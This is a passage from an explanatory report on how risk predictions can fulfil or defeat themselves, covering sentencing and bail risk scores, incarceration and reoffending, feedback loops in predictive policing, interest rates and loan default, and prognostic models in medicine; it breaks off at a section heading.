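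Virginia's tool would have counted Terrell's youth as a sign of risk. After the state adopted it, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. But judges spared young defendants incarceration more often than older ones with the same score, perhaps because they thought young people were less to blame. Simulations suggest that if judges had always followed the tool, the relative increase would have been about 15 points.

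### Scores at bail hearings

Researchers have run randomised trials at bail hearings, where a judge decides on what terms an arrested person can go free before trial. Chance determined whether the judge saw the person's risk score. The person has not been convicted, and the scores predict missing court or committing a new offence before trial, so evidence about bail is not direct evidence about sentencing.

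Two of these trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people on their age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without cash bail or to impose stricter terms. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that researchers assigned cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

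The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the recommendation to 25.6% with it. The judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. The tool did not make the judge better at predicting who would miss court or be arrested again.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the larger Utah trial, which covered 9,855 people arrested in four counties. The judges there made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, any criminal records they chose to look up and, in about half the cases, the Public Safety Assessment. They were generally harsher than the tool. They set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases where they did not see the score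 and 46.1% of all cases where they did.

The tool produces a recommendation for every case, even if the judge never sees it, so the effects of harsh and lenient recommendations can be measured separately. The table shows the share of each group for whom the judge set cash bail, calculated from the counts and percentages that the two teams report.

| Trial and recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
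|---|---|---|
| Dane County, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Dane County, release | 15% | 11% |
| Utah, stricter terms than release | 85% | 84% |
| Utah, release | 80% | 72% |

In Dane County, seeing a harsh recommendation made cash bail about 8 percentage points more likely. This is the effect the first link requires, but the estimate is rough because fewer than 700 cases had a harsh recommendation. In Utah, harsh recommendations had no visible effect, perhaps because judges were already setting cash bail in most of those cases. The tool there mainly increased the share of people released without cash bail, from about 18% to about 24%.

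The Utah trial also tests the whole chain for bail. In the combined published figures, about 17.1% of the people whose judge saw the score had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 16.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. In Dane County, too, the tool had little overall effect on what people did afterwards.

Both trials have limits. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, so cash bail is not the same as detention. The judges also saw scores in some cases but not in others, so what they learned from the tool may have influenced how they handled cases without it. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

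The effect of adopting a risk score can also vary by place. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared people booked into jail just before and just after a court adopted a score. Detention fell, mainly among poor defendants, and there were signs of a small rise in non-violent offending before trial. If that rise was real, it was probably because more people were free to offend.

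Bail differs from sentencing because a bail score predicts what someone will do before trial, which detention largely prevents. A high score that leads to detention is therefore self-defeating at first, but it could still lead to more crime later if the person loses a job or home because of detention.

### Does prison raise later offending?

Prison might make people more likely to reoffend for several reasons. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen mention broken family ties, worse mental health, difficulty finding work and housing after release, the influence of other prisoners, and the stigma of having been in prison. The Loomis opinion cites an American Bar Association warning that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they are placed with higher-risk ones. But prison might also frighten people out of offending or get them off drugs, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect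 is larger.

Simple comparisons can't settle the question either. The Utah trial included people whom the tool recommended releasing but whose judge did not see the recommendation. Among them, 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. Cash bail may have raised the rate, or judges may have set it for people who were already more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues warn that their raw figures can't distinguish these explanations. Some of the research that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite has a similar weakness. It compares prisoners with otherwise similar people on probation, but researchers can match people only on what is in the records, and judges also see information that the records leave out.

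A better method relies on courts that assign cases to judges at random. Some judges send more people to prison than others, so defendants who are alike on average face different chances of prison depending on their judge. If prison raises later offending, the people assigned to strict judges should offend more. Stevenson and Doleac's summary of this research lists two studies that found such an increase and two that did not. Another study compared people on either side of a cutoff in sentencing guidelines and found no sign that prison raised offending.

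Petrich and colleagues (2021) combined 116 studies in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* and found that custody either makes no difference to reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments such as probation. Loeffler and Nagin (2022) focused on studies with stronger designs in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*. Most of these studies found that imprisonment after conviction had little or no effect, but those on detention before trial more often found that it increased later offending.

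So the second link is probably weak for the average prison sentence and stronger for pretrial detention. The argument about scores, however, depends on how prison affects the people whose sentences the score changed. The score doesn't affect people whom every judge would imprison or people whom every judge would release.

In Virginia, the score did change some sentences, because its cutoff sent people to prison who would otherwise have avoided it. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years. The higher score led to harsher sentences, as the argument requires, but then to fewer new charges, so for these people the prediction seems to have been self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling.

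Chance has probably exaggerated that effect. Only 6 more people in every hundred went to jail or prison, yet 8 fewer faced new charges. Longer sentences for people who would have gone to prison anyway could explain part of the gap. When the researchers counted new convictions instead of charges, they found no statistically clear effect. The cutoff was originally set to separate the lowest-risk quarter from everyone else, so people close to it were not the most dangerous defendants. Stevenson and Doleac accept that prison could still increase offending among people with higher scores.

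### Counting from sentencing or from release

Someone in prison can't burgle a house, so custody lowers recorded offending for as long as it lasts, even if it makes the person more dangerous afterwards. A study's result can therefore depend on when researchers start counting offences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people on probation receive 10 new charges a year between them. Another hundred, who were just like them at first, spend a year in prison, which harms them, so they receive 12 charges a year after release. Three years after sentencing, the probation group has 30 charges and the prison group has 24. But if we count the first three years each group spends out of prison, the prison group has 36 charges and the probation group has 30. Counting from sentencing, the prison group does not catch up until the end of the sixth year.

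Counting from release and counting from sentencing are both reasonable, but they measure different things. Virginia's tool predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Stevenson and Doleac counted from sentencing because they wanted to know whether the tool reduced crime, including by keeping people locked up. Their result is therefore better evidence about public safety than about whether the tool's predictions came true more often. Still, the average sentence was under a year, so if prison had made people much more dangerous, this would probably have shown up within seven years, though a modest effect might not have.

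The same researchers also estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia adopted it. In their appendix, they report an increase of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years, from about 19%, which could be due to chance. When they used six or eight years of court records instead of four, the estimate was about one percentage point, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

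This slight increase fits Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's worry, but it is hard to attribute to their mechanism. Overall imprisonment hardly changed, so the mechanism could explain the increase only if prison raised reoffending more among the people imprisoned because of the tool than it would have among those spared because of it. The cutoff results show no sign of that. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes only that the tool did not detectably improve public safety.

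### Multiplying the links

Even if both links hold, their combined effect on the average defendant may be small, because it is the product of the two:

effect of a high score on reoffending = (increase in the chance of prison) × (increase in reoffending caused by prison).

Suppose that a high score raises a defendant's chance of prison by 10 percentage points, and that prison raises the chance of reoffending by 5 points for people imprisoned because of their score. Both numbers are invented, though the first is close to the rough estimate for cash bail in Dane County, and the second would be a fairly pessimistic reading of the research on prison. A high score then raises the chance of reoffending by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Among a thousand high-scoring defendants, a hundred more would go to prison and five more would reoffend, raising the total from, say, 400 to 405.

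By the same formula, if prison lowers reoffending by 5 percentage points, as it may have done near Virginia's cutoff, the high score prevents five people from reoffending. Where prison raises reoffending, a low score that keeps people out of prison also helps to fulfill its own prediction, which is a welcome effect.

Suppose the tool also keeps a hundred out of a thousand low-scoring people out of prison. Five more people then reoffend in the high-scoring group and five fewer in the low-scoring group. Total reoffending stays the same, but the gap between the groups widens by a percentage point, so the tool looks slightly more accurate than it would have if nobody had used it. A state could therefore find no change in its crime rate after adopting a tool even though the tool's predictions were partly self-fulfilling.

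An average effect of half a percentage point can also hide large effects on individuals. In the example, the score made no difference to 900 of the thousand high-scoring defendants, because they would have received the same kind of sentence anyway. It may have made a great difference to each of the other 100, as it did to Terrell, who killed a man he would otherwise never have met.

The average may hide another kind of harm. To build an alternative to ordinary risk scores, Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups by how they would respond to the judge's decision. If the decision is whether to imprison someone, the groups are people who would not offend either way, people who would offend either way, people who would offend only if free, and people who would offend only if imprisoned. The average effect of prison on reoffending is the share of people who would offend only if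 imprisoned minus the share who would offend only if free.

An average of 5 points could therefore mean that prison turns 5 people in a hundred into reoffenders and reforms nobody, or that it turns 25 into reoffenders and reforms 20. An average of zero could mean that prison changes nobody, or that it harms and helps equal numbers. Even a perfect randomised trial would not show which is true, because it compares groups, not individuals.

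### How strong is the case?

The argument is convincing as a claim about what can happen. Scores influence sentences, and prison very likely leads some people into crime. There have probably been real defendants like Terrell, although nobody could identify one with confidence.

The case that risk scores usually increase reoffending through sentencing is weak. Most of the better studies find that prison after conviction has little effect on reoffending, and near Virginia's cutoff harsher sentences were associated with fewer new charges. The case is stronger for bail, because pretrial detention seems to increase later offending and the Dane County judge responded to harsh recommendations. But in Utah the same tool led to more releases, so a bail score doesn't necessarily make decisions harsher.

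None of these studies rules out a small effect. If 40% of high-scoring defendants reoffend anyway, a trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 40.5%. The Utah trial had about 5,000 in each. An effect of that size would also be very hard to detect in routine checks of a tool's accuracy, but across a large prison system it would mean many additional crimes.

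Developers of these tools could learn more by recording each person's sentence and accounting for it when they test their predictions. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no tool whose developers have done this. The statisticians who built a British reconviction score that strongly influenced COMPAS acknowledged in 1998 that a sentence might affect reconviction and that their method ignored this. Any effect of past sentences on reoffending is therefore mixed into the records developers use to build and test new tools.

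## How do past scores and patrols shape the crime records behind new predictions?

Earlier decisions can affect crime records in three ways. A high score can lead to decisions that lengthen a person's criminal record, which then raises their next score. If past judges imprisoned people because of some irrelevant trait, that trait may come to predict reoffending. And police record more of the crime in places they patrol, so if they use those records to decide where to patrol, they can end up back in the same places. Models and simulations show how each of these could create an outcome feedback loop, but nobody seems to have documented a runaway loop in a working system.

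### When one label leads to the next

Most risk assessment tools use criminal history. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, counts earlier misdemeanours, felonies and violent convictions. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, asks what happens if scores also influence that history. He imagines a parole officer who uses a risk score at each meeting to decide whether to impose restrictions such as a curfew. The curfew makes it harder for the parolee to find work, which makes crime more likely and the next score higher.

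In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish loops in which a decision changes the person from loops in which it changes only the recorded facts about them, such as a credit score. A curfew could change both the parolee and their record, since it adds a rule the parolee can break.

In Laufer's model, everyone starts with a one-half chance of a high-risk label, and each label changes the chance of the next one:

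*pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance of a high-risk label at assessment *i*, and *Xᵢ₋₁* is 1 if the previous label was high risk and 0 if it was low. Suppose two identical people get different labels at their first assessment, one high risk and the other low risk, by chance. The first person's chance of a high-risk label next time is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the second person's is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Another high-risk label would raise the first person's chance to 3/4, while a low-risk one would return it to 1/2. Later labels change the chance less because each is a smaller part of a longer history.

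This is the same as drawing balls from an urn that starts with one blue ball (high risk) and one red ball (low risk). After each draw, you put the ball back and add another of the same colour. Each person's chance of being rated high risk eventually settles at some value, and every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Two identical people could therefore end up with chances of 10% and 90%, mainly because of luck in their first few assessments.

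The outcome depends heavily on how many balls you add. Laufer simulated 30 identical defendants over 15 assessments, first adding ten balls at a time and then a tenth of a ball. With ten balls, one high-risk label moves a person from 1/2 to 11/12, and most people end up near 0 or 1. With a tenth of a ball, the same label moves them only to 0.52, and nearly everyone stays near 1/2.

He concludes that the usual way of validating a tool is inadequate. Researchers typically take a group of people released at about the same time and check whether those with high scores were arrested more often over the next year or two. In the model, such a study at the fifteenth assessment would find real differences in risk between people with high and low scores, but it wouldn't show that they were identical at first and that the labels had caused the differences.

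Laufer also claims that a bias too small to detect can grow into a visible difference between groups. His plots don't test this, because all the defendants in them are identical. The basic urn doesn't amplify an initial difference between group averages. If one group starts at 50% and another at 52%, individuals' chances diverge, but the averages stay at 50% and 52%. The gap does grow if the bias recurs. If every assessment adds two percentage points to one group's chance of a high-risk label, the gap is nearly six points by the fifteenth assessment.

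Laufer calls his results "purely theoretical", and they don't show how large the effect is. Nobody has measured how many balls a real label would add to the urn. That depends on how much scores change decisions and how much those decisions change later records, and evidence from courts suggests that both effects are often modest. Real tools also give some old events less weight than recent ones, whereas the urn model weights them all equally.

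### How an irrelevant trait can become a good predictor

Even a person's first score may reflect earlier decisions about other people. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that past judges were especially likely to imprison defendants with blue hair, though hair color has nothing to do with crime. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, blue-haired defendants will reoffend more often than others. A developer who later searches the records for predictors of reoffending will find that blue hair is one.

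Suppose judges imprisoned 80% of blue-haired defendants and 40% of the rest, and that 40% of people reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, whatever their hair colour. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Blue hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend after prison | 40% | 40% |
| Reoffend after probation | 30% | 30% |
| Reoffend overall | 38% | 34% |

The four-point gap is the 40-point difference in imprisonment multiplied by prison's 10-point effect on reoffending. If prison had no effect on reoffending, there would be no gap.

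Blue hair leads to prison, which leads to reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen contrast this with membership of a white supremacist terrorist organisation. Members may also be more likely to go to prison, but membership also leads directly to reoffending, because a member who returns to the group is likely to take part in more attacks. Membership is also associated with other causes of violence, such as owning guns.

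Researchers can tell the two cases apart by controlling for imprisonment, which means comparing people who received the same kind of sentence. In the table, blue-haired defendants reoffend at the same rate as other defendants with the same kind of sentence. Members of the terrorist organisation would still reoffend more often than non-members with the same kind of sentence.

If the developer doesn't make this check and includes blue hair in the tool, blue-haired defendants will get higher scores. Judges who follow the scores will then imprison more of them, even if the judges have no prejudice about hair, so the correlation will persist in the next set of records.

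Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that the check is crude. One problem is that judges know things that the records leave out. Suppose that prison has no effect on reoffending, and that half of all defendants are dangerous, whatever their hair colour. Half of the dangerous people reoffend, compared with a tenth of the others. Judges recognise dangerous people in court and imprison all of them, but they also imprison everyone with blue hair. Overall, 30% of people with blue hair reoffend, as do 30% of everyone else. Among prisoners, the figure is 30% for people with blue hair but 50% for the rest, who were imprisoned only if they were dangerous. Controlling for imprisonment therefore makes blue hair look like a sign of lower risk.

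A trait may predict reoffending among released prisoners partly because of the effects of prison. For instance, if prison harms young people more than older ones, young prisoners will reoffend more often after release, even if age would have made no difference if everyone had been given probation instead.

The records usually show arrests or convictions, not offences. If police stop blue-haired people more often than others, blue hair will predict arrest after both prison and probation, so controlling for the sentence a person received can't remove the bias in how police find crime.

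### The Oakland simulation

Some predictive policing systems forecast where crime will happen instead of who will commit it. PredPol, once one of the largest American vendors, divided a city into small squares and made a forecast for each using only the type, place and time of past crimes. It adapted its algorithm from earthquake models. Each recorded crime raised the forecast for its square, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect faded with time. Police then gave extra attention to the squares with the highest forecasts.

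In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate estimate of drug use. They combined a national survey with data on Oakland's population and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

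The forecasts so far had not influenced the records, so there was no feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and assumed that police would find 20% more crime in every square it selected. They added these extra crimes to the data for later forecasts, and the gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and other squares grew larger than it did without the extra crimes.

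The first result used real police records, although the estimates of drug use may be wrong for particular neighbourhoods. The feedback loop depends on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed. They note in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that law professor Andrew Ferguson called their study "hypothetical" because Oakland doesn't use the software and police don't typically use the algorithm for drug crime.

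### A runaway urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain how such a loop could arise. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the area the officer didn't visit.

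If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn behaves like Laufer's. Each area's share of patrols settles at a random value, and the data never show that the crime rates are equal.

Now suppose that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. If the officer divides visits equally, B produces that share of the new records. But the officer then visits B more often because of those records, and so records still more crime there. When B gets 90% of the visits, it produces 90.8% of the new records. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of visits, so in the end the officer goes only to B.

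This result describes the very long run: if the urn starts with a hundred balls of each colour, B's share would take trillions of recorded crimes to drift up to 90%. The loop is much faster when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of them. When they replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, the split varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

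They also propose a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, they will discover nine times as much crime in A even if the crime rates are the same. Discarding 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B leaves amounts proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal. If B has more crime, the difference still appears in the data. Alternatively, police can keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey researchers do when they have interviewed too many people from one group.

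In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right split. It requires police to know how likely they were to patrol each area. It also assumes that an officer is equally good at discovering crime everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

Real police data also include crimes that residents report, wherever the patrols are. In the urn model, these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the area with the 11% rate ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the area with the higher rate gets 73% instead of 67%. These errors are far smaller than the error of sending every patrol to one area. But in the simulations, PredPol's algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even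 with many reported crimes.

### More crime or more recorded crime?

In both the Oakland simulation and the urn model, patrols affect only how much crime police record, but real patrols may also deter crime. Suppose an area has 100 offences a month and police record 30 of them. Extra patrols deter 10 offences but raise the share that police record to 40%. Police now record 36 of 90 offences, so recorded crime has risen by a fifth even though actual crime has fallen by a tenth.

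Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of crime. Police have to look for drug possession, so the number of offences they record depends on where they look, whereas most burglary victims discover the crime themselves. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6%.

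PredPol used this distinction to defend its product, stating that it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations to make its predictions (cited in Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports, including some that didn't lead to an arrest. She argued that any set of police records will be uneven, either because of where police look or because of who calls them.

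When a system uses only residents' reports of burglary and car theft, patrols have much less opportunity to generate the records behind its predictions, so we can infer little from the Oakland simulation about how strong the feedback loop would be. But those reports may still give an inaccurate picture of where crime happens.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The best field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Every day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. The boxes came from either PredPol's method or a human analyst, assigned at random, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts used reported crimes to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

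*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests when an algorithm chose the boxes for police to patrol with arrests when analysts chose them. The proportions of Black, Latino and white arrestees did not differ detectably. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's boxes (8.5%) than in the analysts' (14.9%). Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly under the algorithm.

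This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' choices did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show either method was fair. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest. Dividing arrests by crimes could hide part of the effect of patrols, because officers who spend more time in a box may both record more crimes and make more arrests there.

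The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. It lasted five to eight months in each division. Because the two methods alternated at random, crimes that officers recorded while following one method's map could influence later maps from both methods. A loop might therefore have affected both the algorithm and the analysts without creating a difference between them.

The crime results suggest that predictions can be self-defeating. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's predictions and 3.5% with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Police made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so arrests could hardly have created a feedback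 loop there. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, however, found no clear reduction in crime.

### Uneven reporting by victims

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether predictions are fair when they are based only on victims' reports. They built a simulation from a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it to the police. Depending on the district, 13% to 33% of victims had. The researchers simulated six years of crime, removed the unreported crimes, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. The model then picked the 50 squares, each a kilometre across, where it predicted the most crime.

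The Usaquén district had the highest share of crime victims in the city but the lowest reporting rate. The model predicted only about a fifth of the actual number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where a larger share of victims reported crimes, it predicted 26% too many. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate made the number of hot spots more accurate, but the model still often picked the wrong map squares. Reporting rates for whole districts don't show which squares have the most unreported crime.

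This is a bias in the data, not a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting. A loop could arise if patrols change how willing people are to call the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that residents report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Respectful patrols could therefore lead to more reports, which would bring more patrols, while heavy-handed patrols could lead to fewer reports. The areas that will report least are also hard to guess. In the American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate, and poorer neighbourhoods did not consistently report less.

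### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica. According to slides published by the National Academies, the company was winding down in 2024, and SoundThinking had bought HunchLab, a competing product. But Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that Baltimore's police have used predictive policing tools since about 2018 without first evaluating their likely long-term effects on the city.

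Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight scenarios, treating Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of crimes. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and in four of the scenarios residents also reported 40% of crimes.

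PredPol's algorithm and hot-spot policing both concentrated patrols over time, so abandoning the algorithm wouldn't necessarily remove the loop. On average, the algorithm detected more crime, and it usually treated Black and White neighbourhoods more equally. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some conditions, the loop led to more officers in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the city and its records.

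Semsar and colleagues also say that few researchers have studied how these biases change over time in deployed systems. The closest evidence is The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), which analysed predictions PredPol had made for police departments. The software predicted crime more often in poorer areas and in areas where more Black and Latino people lived. But The Markup could not establish whether officers had patrolled the predicted places, or whether the predictions had led to any particular stop or arrest. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the predictions created the pattern or only repeated one already in the records.

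## What happens in lending, medicine and schools?

A high risk score can help cause the outcome it predicts, help prevent it, or make no difference. A lender may charge a risky borrower more, which makes default somewhat more likely. Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect to die, whereas a school may give extra help to a student it expects to drop out. Some child welfare workers look at the score but still do what they had already decided to do.

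### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

Lenders charge higher rates to people they already consider risky, so a link between high rates and default doesn't show that high rates cause default. Karlan and Zinman (2009) explain that offering rates at random does not fully solve this problem, because people who are likely to default may be more willing to accept an expensive loan. They worked with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year, and randomised the rate in the offer letter separately from the rate in the contract. This let them isolate the effect of the contract rate by comparing borrowers who had accepted the same offer but were charged different rates.

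An experiment with a Mexican credit card that accounted for 15% of the country's first-time formal loans gives an idea of how large this effect is. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19% of borrowers defaulted over 26 months. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered the default rate by 2.5 points, but had no effect on the newest borrowers.

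That is about a twelfth of a percentage point of default for each percentage point of interest. If a lender added one point of interest for every point of predicted risk, its sensitivity would be about 0.08, compared with 0.5 for the invented mortgage lender. Retraining would then raise a default rate of 10% to about 11%, rather than to 20%. This is only a rough guide, because other lenders may raise rates more steeply and other borrowers may react more strongly.

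The Mexican experiment also tested larger minimum payments. Doubling them raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment but lowered it by 1 point afterwards, possibly because borrowers had less debt by then. A lender that retrained its model during the experiment would have learned that larger minimum payments raise default, but later data would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

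Higher interest rates cause default in other ways besides leaving people short of cash. In *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, Aydın (2024) compared types of debt relief in a randomised experiment. Cutting the interest rate affected late payment the most, even though it reduced borrowers' payments the least. Borrowers also reacted to payments due in the future, whether or not they could afford their current ones.

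There is good evidence for the link between rates and default, but nobody seems to have measured the whole loop from score to rate to default to the next score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* opens with the lending loop but gives no data on it. Lenders may also fail to recognise the effect. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that a lender may change how it sets rates after collecting the data for a new model. Any resulting change in defaults looks like ordinary prediction error. Random variation in rates would help lenders detect the effect, and some lenders have it. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, used an experiment at a large online lender to estimate borrowers' demand and the lender's costs.

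A lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so its records don't show which rejections were mistakes. In medicine, a mistaken prediction can produce records that seem to confirm it.

### When doctors withdraw life support

Doctors try to predict which patients in a coma will recover. If the outlook is poor, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses how this affects medical knowledge, as well as the patients who might have lived.

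Suppose a test gives a bad result for 100 patients, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. All 100 die, so the test looks perfect, even if 20 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. To find out how often the test is wrong, doctors would need to follow similar patients who stayed on life support despite a bad result.

The prediction changed how the other 80 patients died, but not whether they died. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these "operative" cases still make learning harder, because in the records they look the same as the deaths of patients who would have recovered.

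Such a mistake can also arise when a prediction that was once correct becomes outdated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who can receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without it, more of them die. If the technology later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't notice, because it no longer uses ECMO on patients like them.

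### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a model by how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome scored higher than a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

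In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and then treats only those with the best chance. The model gives low scores to patients with fast-growing tumours, because they tend to die sooner. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

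The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. At first, both shares are 60 out of 100. Once the centre uses the model, they become 60 out of 80 survivors and 80 out of 120 non-survivors. The model now ranks patients better because 20 more patients in the low-score group die within six months.

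The proof covers a simple case. Before the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. The model then divides patients by a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the tumour grows fast, and doctors treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of survival. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group is certain to survive or to die. If treatment never reduces either group's chance of survival, using the model this way can't lower the AUC. If doctors previously treated everyone, and treatment was helping the group that now goes without, using the model harms that group.

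van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling whenever its AUC doesn't fall after deployment. This describes how the model ranks patients and doesn't imply that any particular prediction came true because of how doctors used it. The result also doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on old records, so good performance there is no protection.

Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated the same people as before, or they changed treatment only for people whose outcomes it doesn't affect.

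But the centre might respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would continue to deny them radiotherapy. At this stable point, the model is calibrated and has a higher AUC than the original, but using it still does the same harm.

### Warnings that seem wrong because they work

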